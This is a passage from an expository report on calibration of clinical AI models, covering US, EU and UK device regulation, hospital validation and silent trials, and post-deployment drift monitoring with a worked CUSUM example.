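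Multiple-choice questions are still useful because evaluators can mark them without a judge and run thousands of them after every update. A model that is confident and wrong when it has all the facts is unlikely to be reliable when some are missing. Evaluators can therefore reasonably use these questions to reject models early, but not to set the confidence threshold for a consultation or to support a claim about the error rate in consultations.

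An evaluation can fall between an exam and an open conversation. *CliniCARE-Bench* uses real records and requires systems to find the evidence, but it allows only four verdicts, two of which are ways to decline. A developer can design a product in the same way, so that it gives its explanation in free text but presents the decision clinicians will act on as a fixed set of outcomes, each with a probability. Evaluators could then test those probabilities with the calibration curves and exact bounds they use for any other clinical model, and check the explanation separately.

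## What medical device regulators require

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires companies to show that a clinical AI system's probabilities are calibrated, or to report its results at stated answer rates, before they sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does require evidence of calibration for at least one type of device, software that predicts breast cancer from mammograms.

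### Routes to the US market

In the United States, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for tasks such as scheduling or billing.

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A new device without a predicate goes into class III automatically, whatever its risk, as FDA (2026) notes in an order on imaging software. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding review. To avoid this, the company can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to put the device in a lower class.

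When the FDA puts a new device type in class II, it sets special controls, which are legally binding conditions for every device of that type. The first device can then serve as a predicate for later devices (Pharmacy Times, 2025), which must meet the same conditions.

A 510(k) clearance does not prove that a device is well calibrated. If the maker of the predicate device measured only sensitivity and specificity, the maker of a new device may be able to rely on the same measures unless the special controls require more.

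### A binding calibration condition

On 30 May 2025 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Clairity Breast, also listed as Clairity Allix5. The software analyses a screening mammogram and gives the probability that the woman has breast cancer or will develop it within five years. The special controls, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces, require "clinically justified measures of discrimination and calibration" in the intended patient population. The company must also calculate the agreement between predicted and observed risk "across the range of risks expected" in that population.

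To meet the second requirement, the company needs something close to a calibration curve, which the STRATOS statisticians also recommend. A ratio of observed to expected cancers would not be enough. The requirement covers risk categories as well as scores, so it still applies if a company reports "high risk" instead of "4%".

But the condition sets no pass mark. The company chooses and justifies its measures, and FDA reviewers decide whether the agreement is good enough. The condition also covers only the probabilities, so it does not require a company selling a version that refers uncertain mammograms to a radiologist to report errors at each answer rate.

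Conditions for other device types are looser. The US federal rule *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as examples of suitable measures, but not calibration. Another device type came from Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure (FDA, 2022). According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210 — Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator*, labelling for this type must give the expected performance for all intended populations and environments. That could include calibration, but the requirement doesn't specifically mention it.

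The difference between the lesion and breast-cancer rules makes some sense, because software can help a radiologist characterise a visible lesion without giving a probability, whereas a five-year risk is useful only as a number to act on. But some diagnostic software also displays a probability, and a doctor may act on it just as they would on a five-year risk.

### Software outside the FDA's review

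Some decision support software for clinicians isn't legally a device, so its makers need no clearance. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the considerations include whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

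Independent review is a poor safeguard against miscalibration. The model from earlier sections multiplies every patient's odds by five, so it predicts 68% for a patient whose risk is 30%. A doctor could look at the blood tests behind that prediction and agree that the patient is at high risk, but could not tell that the figure should be 30%. Only a comparison with the outcomes of many patients would reveal the error. A calibration requirement for devices would therefore leave some software that needs the test untested, unless Congress changed the exemption or hospitals ran the test themselves.

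Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop for their own use. He opposes both treating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

### Draft guidance and plans for recalibration

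In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled device software and how they should manage it after launch. The agency asked for comments by 7 April 2025, including on plans for monitoring performance, according to ContentEngine's *FDA Issues Comprehensive Draft Guidance for Developers of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reported that finishing the guidance was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, to be done if resources allowed. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA also plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI in the same period, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, and a company can use another method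 if it satisfies the law.

A separate tool, the predetermined change control plan, matters more for calibration. In it, a company describes the changes it intends to make after launch and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The definition of at least one device type now includes such a plan, according to eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*.

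Recalibration suits this kind of plan because a company can specify it almost completely in advance. For the covid-19 model discussed earlier, the plan might let the company refit the intercept and slope on 500 recent patients from a hospital, then test the result on 949 others. The company would release the update only if the calibration curve's confidence band stayed within stated limits around the decision threshold. Without a plan, the company might have to ask the FDA about each update, and might leave a model miscalibrated to avoid doing so. A plan also stops the company from trying several repairs and reporting the one that happened to look best.

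Changing the decision threshold is harder to approve in advance. Moving it from 10% to 5% implies a different judgement about how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and a plan that allowed this freely would let the company change the purpose of the test. A recalibration plan would be safer if it allowed changes only to the probabilities.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

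On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency doubts that tests designed for software with limited inputs and fixed outputs will work for these devices. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) had already noted that when a device can respond to almost anything, it may be hard to confirm the limits of its intended use. That is also a problem for any statistical guarantee, which applies only to a defined population of cases.

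FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. On its page for the paper, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

*Two axes of risk*

The FDA suggests judging a device's risk by what the device does and by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels for the first factor: giving information without directing action, giving information that directs action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. Because of the second factor, a device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as lower risk than an equally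 independent device that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA gives a risk score for future heart disease as its example of information that doesn't direct action, but such a score can in effect determine treatment. If clinicians prescribe a drug to everyone with a score above 10%, they will treat a patient who scores 13%, and will be wrong to do so if the score should have been 3%. The FDA is considering placing laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing higher on the harm axis because users often can't check the basis for the result. The same reasoning applies to predicted risks.

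*Tests of competency*

The FDA drew on the way doctors qualify for its approach to testing devices before marketing. A device would first go through benchmarking, which resembles a written exam, and then clinical confirmation, which resembles supervised practice. Companies would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the most detailed account, lists ten elements of benchmarking. One of the three on safety is "Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", which counts false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Two other elements penalize excessive caution. One treats sending too many people for urgent care as an error, as well as sending too few, and the other counts excessive refusals as failures.

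This comes close to the calibration-aware evaluation that Lechuga López and colleagues call for, because it tests calibration and referral together and penalises a device that refers everyone. But Crowell & Moring note that the FDA doesn't expect every element to apply to every device. "Calibration" may also have a narrower meaning here than it does for a risk model. A chatbot that adds "I'm not certain" to contested answers avoids false confidence, but this doesn't show that the diagnoses it rates at 80% are right 80% of the time.

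Clinical confirmation could come from tests on past patients' data, running the device in the background during real care, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, or prospective studies. The FDA would not ask for a prospective study of every device.

For answers with no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a typical clinician. Calibration measured against a consensus holds only for that consensus. Clinicians often disagree, as the dermatologists in the earlier skin-image study did, so a device that is well calibrated to one panel could be poorly calibrated to another. The FDA would also allow a language model to act as judge if it met the same demands for independence as a human expert, though an independent judge can still be inaccurate.

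The FDA's paper doesn't settle what a device must achieve to pass. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, points out that the FDA discusses acceptance criteria without explaining how companies should derive them, and argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that this question should come before any discussion of how to assess devices. Covington notes that the FDA also doesn't specify how much scrutiny each part of the risk grid would bring, or how the grid relates to classes I to III. The agency concedes that some of its proposed studies may not have the usual statistical power, and one of its 26 questions asks how to choose the sample size.

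*Less evidence before sale, more after it*

The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept greater uncertainty about a device before it goes on the market if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could consist of repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declines in performance. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that a supplier makes to its language model without their involvement.

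In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA noted that companies mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that the agency wanted ideas for detecting and correcting changes in the devices' behavior.

### Responses to the paper

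The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Innolitics strongly favours requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterwards. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one population, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. It also argues that continuous monitoring would catch failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about the limits of premarket studies is sound.

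Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Existing guidance already allows the agency to authorise some devices with open questions about effectiveness and collect the missing data later, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns against sharp category lines, because companies would design products to fall just on the easier side. The Chamber also dislikes the idea of general "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks that identify where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't, and "what uncertainties remain". This industry group is asking for much of what a curve of errors against answer rate would show, although it also wants industry and standards bodies to help set the tests.

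Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their AI tools, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has any authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

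Formal policy may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. The plan to issue draft guidance in fiscal 2027 suggests a faster pace this time, but a draft would still be two steps from any binding requirement.

### The European Union

Two EU laws apply to AI in medical devices, the older being the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess it before sale. The regulation requires software to show "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. Diagnostic devices must have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability", and the manufacturer must state the limits of their accuracy.

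A notified body could read these words as covering calibration, but it doesn't have to ask for a calibration curve. Two notified bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The manufacturer's instructions must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act sets no error limit or confidence level for it.

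The manufacturer therefore has much freedom in choosing a measure of accuracy, and some measures can make the wrong model look better. As the ADNEX example showed, a company that declared the share of correct classifications as its measure could have a reason to sell a miscalibrated version.

Technical standards could close the gap. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. If the standard on accuracy required a calibration curve whenever a system outputs a probability, most manufacturers would probably produce one, even though the AI Act never uses the word "calibration". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the Act but missed their original 2025 deadline.

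As adopted, the Act applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. Because of the delay, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these duties until 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed a revision of the device rules that would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. On any of these timetables, Article 15 doesn't yet bind the makers of AI medical devices, and the Medical Device Regulation remains the main law governing their products.

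### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. They contain similar general language about reliability and performance but no calibration requirement. They also place much medical software in class I, where the manufacturer declares its own product compliant and no outside body checks the evidence. A company could therefore sell some risk calculators without showing anyone a calibration curve.

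The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move more software into higher risk classes. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through the difficulties of testing particular AI devices. In September 2025 the agency announced a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare and asked it to recommend a new framework during 2026. The commission's recommendations will bind manufacturers only if the government or the MHRA turns them into rules.

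In October 2026, British and American officials were still describing frameworks for generative AI as work in progress, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Neither country has decided what evidence to require, so this is a good time to propose a calibration requirement in either one.

### Should the law require calibration?

The condition for breast-cancer software could be extended into a wider rule. Before selling any device that shows a probability or a risk category, its maker would have to provide a calibration curve from the intended population. For a device that refers uncertain cases, the maker would also have to provide the error rate at the answer rates it recommends.

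The main argument for a legal rule is that voluntary practice has failed. Statisticians have recommended calibration tests for years, yet many studies of clinical models still omit them. Companies have little reason to add these tests on their own, since a buyer who sees a high AUROC won't notice they are missing. The provider groups' argument also applies. A developer can collect patients from many hospitals and run one large test, while a small hospital may never see enough cases to run its own.

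*Unlike devices*

One calibration measure can't suit every device. Software that only sorts scans for a radiologist doesn't need calibrated probabilities, and a chatbot's answer may not come with a probability. A limit on expected calibration error (ECE) would also let a useless model pass if it gives every patient the same probability.

This is a good argument against a single number, but not against the rule described above, which depends on what the device displays. A tool that shows only a reading order would be exempt. The chatbot would also be exempt unless it gave a confidence level, in which case the company would have to show that its confidence levels are calibrated.

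*A fixed pass mark*

A universal pass mark would create the sharp lines that the Chamber of Commerce fears. Suppose the law required the ratio of observed to expected events to be between 0.9 and 1.1. In a test on 1,000 patients with an event rate of 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would fall outside these limits about 29% of the time by chance. Regulators could instead require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within the limits, but the test would need about 380 events even if the measured ratio were exactly 1.

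The acceptable error also depends on how close a prediction is to the decision threshold. It is better for the company to propose error limits around that threshold before the test, and for the regulator to accept or reject them. The limits would then be less consistent between products, but publishing them would at least let hospitals compare the products.

*The burden of data*

Calibration tests need more patients than discrimination tests, especially when the outcome is rare. If 2% of women develop breast cancer within five years, about 15,600 women are needed to estimate the ratio of observed to expected cases with the same relative precision, based on the formula used earlier for the covid-19 model.

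A requirement on this scale would favour large companies and common diseases. Where old records exist, they reduce the cost, since a company can run today's software on mammograms from six years ago and look up what happened to the patients. For rare diseases, regulators could accept a wider confidence band if the company states it plainly on the label. It helps doctors to know that a predicted 5% could mean anything from 2% to 10%.

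*Gaming*

Companies could also game the test, most easily by recalibrating a model and assessing it on the same patients. They could choose an easy population or drop patients with missing data. A written specification and separate test data would prevent much of this. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA's discussion paper also considers letting qualified independent organisations maintain test datasets and run part of the assessment. That would be the strongest protection, provided the datasets stay private, because a language model may already have been trained on a public benchmark.

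A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis will seem to overestimate the risk once it is in use. If the law also requires calibration after sale, the company might have to lower the model's risk estimates until its useful warnings no longer alert doctors. A legal test should therefore apply before deployment or specify the treatment under which the prediction holds.

*Delay*

Every extra test before sale delays good devices, and patients can die waiting for them. Monitoring after sale can reasonably replace some premarket evidence when outcomes are known quickly. A hospital that uses a model to predict whether patients will develop sepsis within two days can compare predictions with outcomes after a few weeks, and withdraw the model if the predicted risks are wrong.

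The same comparison takes five years for a five-year cancer risk prediction. By then, women with falsely low predictions may have skipped the extra screening that would have found their tumours early. Repeating benchmarks or watching for changes in the inputs can't replace those outcomes. The case for testing calibration before sale is strongest for long-term predictions, for which the FDA has already required it, and for decisions that clinicians can't reverse after monitoring reveals a mistake.

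## Hospital approval and monitoring after deployment

A hospital can require proof of calibration before it uses a product, even where the law doesn't. Its AI committee can refuse a product, ask the vendor for more evidence, test the system on local patients, and switch it off if it stops working. Few committees have time to do all this for every product. UChicago Medicine sorts each proposal by risk before anyone evaluates it (Dyrda, 2026, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*). The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the effort to the risk. A scheduling tool may need only a brief check, but a model that decides who gets immediate antibiotics needs every step below.

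### The evidence file

The file should start with a full account of how the developers built and tested the model. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline from 2024, lists 27 items for such an account, including how the developers measured calibration, discrimination and clinical utility. A complete account can still describe a bad study, so the committee also needs a way to judge the methods.

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) provide a tool, *PROBAST+AI*, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. They recommend that healthcare professionals use it before buying a model. Several questions would catch faults described in earlier sections. One is whether the developers tested the model only on the patients they used to build it. Another is whether developers who rebalanced their data to include more cases of a rare outcome then recalibrated the model.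 The first version of the Kawasaki disease model would have failed that question. The last is whether the test used suitable measures, such as calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Assessors also judge whether the study's patients and outcome match the intended use, because a sound study may still be of little use to a particular hospital.

None of the 34 questions covers the referral of uncertain cases. A committee considering a selective system should therefore ask for the error rate at the proposed answer rate, and for the predicted risks of the patients the system would refer.

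The file also needs results from the hospital's own patients. An interview in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* advises health systems to treat local validation as "nonnegotiable", citing the Epic sepsis model. A hospital can first test the model on past records and then run a silent trial.

The last part of the file is the contract. Kelly proposes that the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer check the vendor's calibration evidence every year, and again after a model update or a change in the patient population. If calibration departs "materially" from its level at deployment, the options are to look for the cause, recalibrate or retrain the model, or suspend it. If the problem affects only one subgroup, the vendor can exclude that group from the model's stated uses.

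Kelly leaves the meaning of "materially" to local agreement, but gives a statistically significant rise in calibration error as an example. A clause that used expected calibration error (ECE) would cause disputes, because ECE is higher on average in small samples. A hospital that compared its own small sample with the vendor's large one could see an apparent deterioration in a model that hadn't changed. A better clause would use the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) and the calibration curve near the decision threshold, with a minimum number of patients for each check.

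Kelly's promises are governance commitments and don't settle who is liable. A purchase contract also needs to give the hospital access to every stored prediction, notice before each update, and the right to suspend the system without a penalty. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) includes sample clauses and a checklist to complete before buying, both written mainly to detect racial bias.

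In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed dividing liability for clinical AI among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, with distinct responsibilities for each (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine who pays if a patient is harmed. These clauses matter for calibration because a vendor that pays nothing when a wrong probability leads to harm has less reason to keep checking its model's probabilities.

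### How often the evidence exists

Many published models would not meet the requirements in the first part of the file. Of the 69 studies that Ganeshan and Magesh (2026) reviewed in *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, 31 (45%) reported any measure of calibration, 12 tested the model on patients from elsewhere, and three tested it prospectively in a clinical setting. The model with the highest accuracy, 99.9%, had no external test. The 45% figure is generous, since a single Hosmer–Lemeshow P value counted as a measure of calibration, but it is still higher than the shares in the earlier reviews of antibiotic resistance and joint replacement.

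A vendor may have results that it hasn't published, so a committee should ask before it rejects a product. But it can't assume that other hospitals have already checked. The US government's health technology office, ASTP/ONC, analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic health records. Among those users:

| | Tested or monitored at least some models | All or most models |
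|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% |

In the 2023 survey, 63% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, so practice seems to be improving. MedTech Dive reported a separate analysis of the 2023 data, which found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own tools, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system.

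These figures probably overstate how many hospitals check calibration. A hospital that measured only AUROC could still be counted as having evaluated accuracy. Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and one person responded for each hospital, usually the chief information officer. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) welcomes the high rates of evaluation but notes that its depth varies.

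### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients but stores its output where clinicians can't see it. The trial shows whether laboratory results reach the model in time and how often an input is missing at the moment of prediction, which past records can't show. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists calibration, discrimination, net benefit, the frequency of alerts and results by subgroup as the core evidence from such a trial.

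In a silent trial, doctors don't see the model's predictions, so they can't act on them and change the outcomes being measured. The trial may be the hospital's last chance to measure risk under its current care without any influence from the model.

*Alert and referral volume*

The volume of alerts or referrals is the quickest thing to measure because it doesn't depend on patient outcomes. If a system would refer 20% of 500 patients in its first month, the 95% interval for the referral rate is about 16% to 24%, which is narrow enough for the hospital to work out whether it has enough staff.

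A model can raise more alerts than a hospital expects. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* simulated continuous monitoring with data from several hospitals, using an alert threshold of 50%. One model raised alerts for 7.1% to 7.6% of cases without kidney injury, and staff would have had to evaluate 1.5 to 2.4 alerts for each true case. Another raised alerts for more than 98.6% of cases without kidney injury, and at one site staff would have had to evaluate 564 for each true case. Recalibration cut the deep-learning models' Brier scores by 76% to 94%, which means that many of their original probabilities were far from correct.

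*How long a trial must run*

Calibration takes longer to establish. The variance formula for O/E gives the number of events needed for a chosen precision. A standard error of 0.1 gives a 95% interval from about 18% below the measured ratio to 22% above it. The table shows how long a hospital with 500 eligible patients a month would need to reach this precision, both for all patients and for a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them.

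| Event rate | Events needed | Patients needed | Months, all patients | Months, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 400 | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 2 | 9 |
| 3% | 97 | 3,233 | 6–7 | 32 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 | 20 | 99 |

The hospital must then wait for the last patients' outcomes. A calibration curve and a bound on a rare error both need more patients than this. A hospital that scans 2,000 patients a month, 2% of whom have had a stroke, would need seven and a half months to find the 299 strokes in the earlier example.

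A trial of a few months can detect a large overall error in the predictions of a common outcome, but it has too few patients to show that the model is well calibrated for a small subgroup or a rare disease. Hospitals in the same system can pool their patients to check those cases, provided they also look at each site separately. The committee should fix the trial's length in advance, because a hospital that keeps extending a trial until the model passes will eventually approve some bad models by chance.

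*Two live tests*

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and that the researchers grouped the results by month. They listed accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1 score as the metrics they collected, but not calibration.

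The trial was large enough for a rough check of calibration. If 10% of the children had very long stays, that would be about 105 stays, and a measured O/E of 1 would have a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.20. For a single month, with about 175 admissions, the interval would be from 0.64 to 1.56. Monthly figures based on so few admissions are useful for spotting a broken data feed, but they are too imprecise for judging calibration.

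*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports, from live data, that a change in the type of mammography machine doubled the share of women whom the AI system would have recalled for more tests. The scans used to set the system's threshold were taken eight years before the prospective test, and by then human readers were recalling fewer healthy women. The study concludes that a threshold chosen for one site may be unsafe at another.

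*After the silent trial*

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will understand the output, ignore it or trust it too much, because they don't see it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends following the silent phase with a small pilot in ordinary work. It then recommends a study that compares patients' outcomes with those of a concurrent group. For a low-risk tool, the pilot may be enough.

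Getting permission for a silent trial can be harder than running one. Some research review boards have borrowed FDA standards to decide how risky an AI study is, according to UC San Diego's response to the White House AI Action Plan. As a result, researchers and AI companies may face more scrutiny than a health record vendor whose model does the same thing. The response attributes this to unclear guidance about which tools are medical devices. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by applying one internal standard to every model with the same function, whoever made it.

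### Guidance and rules for US hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a product, and then monitor it in proportion to its risk. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify a measure of calibration or a limit on error. A hospital committee can still cite it when demanding the evidence file, and hospitals could have a strong incentive to follow it if the Joint Commission made it a requirement for accreditation.

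A federal transparency rule has given hospitals some of this information. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health record software have had to show users 31 items about each predictive model they supply, including how they tested its validity and fairness. The rule doesn't prescribe a calibration measure. It also covers only tools from the record vendor, not tools from other companies or tools that hospitals build themselves (HIT Consultant, 2025). In the 2024 survey, 52% of hospitals with predictive AI used tools from other companies and 50% used their own.

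In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements, and Runquist's November 2026 paper discusses how well its advice applies "as US federal requirements are narrowed". A hospital that wants the information should therefore require it by contract, so that a change in federal rules can't remove the obligation.

*Models that hospitals build themselves*

Most academic centres assume that the FDA has no authority over AI they build for their own patients, according to a researcher quoted in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported Gottlieb's 2026 proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create a separate regime for these models.

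The Penn LDI article describes CLIA, the federal law on clinical laboratories, as a possible template for such a regime. Under CLIA, oversight depends on how complex a test is and how much harm a wrong result could do. Laboratories must also analyse samples whose correct values an outside body already knows. Similarly, an outside body could send a hospital anonymous records with known outcomes and compare the AI model's predictions with those outcomes. This would catch software faults and wrong units, but it would not establish local calibration, because the records would come from other hospitals' patients.

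Unless Congress acts, a centre that builds its own model is also its evaluator and customer. It should at least have people who didn't build the model run the final test, on patients whose data the builders haven't seen.

### Drift after deployment

Approval of a clinical AI system applies to the patients and clinical practice of a particular period. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration often failed before discrimination did. Early in deployment, the AUROC of two of the systems was still close to its original value, but their calibration slope and intercept had already changed. An older study by Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in models of acute kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients about as well but increasingly overestimated their risk.

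A hospital that tracks only AUROC will discover some failures late. Until then, the number of patients above the treatment threshold may rise or fall for no medical reason.

*Delayed outcomes*

A hospital can't check a model's calibration until the outcomes are known. This delay is trivial for a model that predicts sepsis within two days. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, the hospital must leave out patients whose predictions are less than 30 days old. If half of the 30-day deaths happen after day 10 and the hospital counts deaths at day 10, even a perfectly calibrated model will have a ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) of about 0.5.

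While it waits for patient outcomes, the hospital can monitor the average predicted risk, the referral rate and the share of missing inputs. A sudden jump in any of these after a software update or a new scanner is a good reason to investigate. Steady values are weaker evidence that the model is still calibrated, because patients' risk can change even when the inputs don't.

### An alarm rule

Suppose a hospital uses a model on 200 patients a month, each with a predicted risk of 10%, so it expects 20 events. If it tests each month's count at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model has a 46% chance of causing at least one false alarm within a year. Wider alarm limits would prevent most false alarms but could miss a moderate rise in events that lasts for months.

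A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control, deals with both problems by carrying evidence forward. The hospital first chooses a change worth detecting. Here it is a rise in every patient's odds to R = 1.5 times the predicted odds, which would raise a 10% risk to 14.3%. A score starts at 1. For each patient with predicted risk p, the hospital multiplies the score by

R / (1 − p + Rp) if the patient has the event

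1 / (1 − p + Rp) if not

At a risk of 10%, these factors are 1.43 and 0.95. At the end of each month, a score below 1 resets to 1, and a score above 100 triggers the alarm.

| Month | Events | Multiplier for the month | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 3 | 28 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 26 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 27 | 3.3 | 35 |
| 6 | 28 | 4.9 | 175 |

The alarm sounds in month 6. No single month is unusual, since about 95% of months would have between 12 and 28 events if the model were calibrated. But the last four months had 109 events in total, and the model predicted 80.

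With a limit of 100, false alarms come at least 100 months apart on average if the model is calibrated, because each month's multiplier then averages exactly 1. If the odds rise by half, the alarm goes off after about three months. A lower limit would detect the change faster but cause more false alarms. To catch overestimated risks as well, the hospital can keep a second score with R = 1/1.5, which reduces the guaranteed average gap between false alarms to 50 months.

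The guarantee depends on the model being calibrated when the score starts, so the hospital should first correct any error that the silent trial found. The score also adds up evidence from all patients, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Separate scores for important subgroups, or for patients near the decision threshold, would reveal such errors, but each one adds false alarms.

### When treatment changes the outcomes

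A successful model can set off the second alarm. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for 100 patients a month and a 5% risk for another 400, and both figures are correct for the care the hospital provided before deployment. The model predicts 40 + 20 = 60 events a month. If doctors use the predictions to treat the first group and prevent half of its events, only 40 events occur in total. The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) falls to 0.67, even though the model is helping patients.

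Recalibrating on these records would be a mistake because it would lower the first group's predicted risk to 20%. If the treatment threshold is 25%, doctors would stop treating these patients, and 20 more people a month would have the event. Treatment can also hide a real fault, since the events it prevents may offset a rise in the underlying risk.

The hospital can calculate the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) separately for flagged and unflagged patients. If the ratio is 0.5 among flagged patients and 1 among the rest, treatment is a plausible explanation. If the ratio is too low in both groups, the disease has probably become less common. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a model whose predictions have become too extreme can also overestimate risk mainly in the flagged group.

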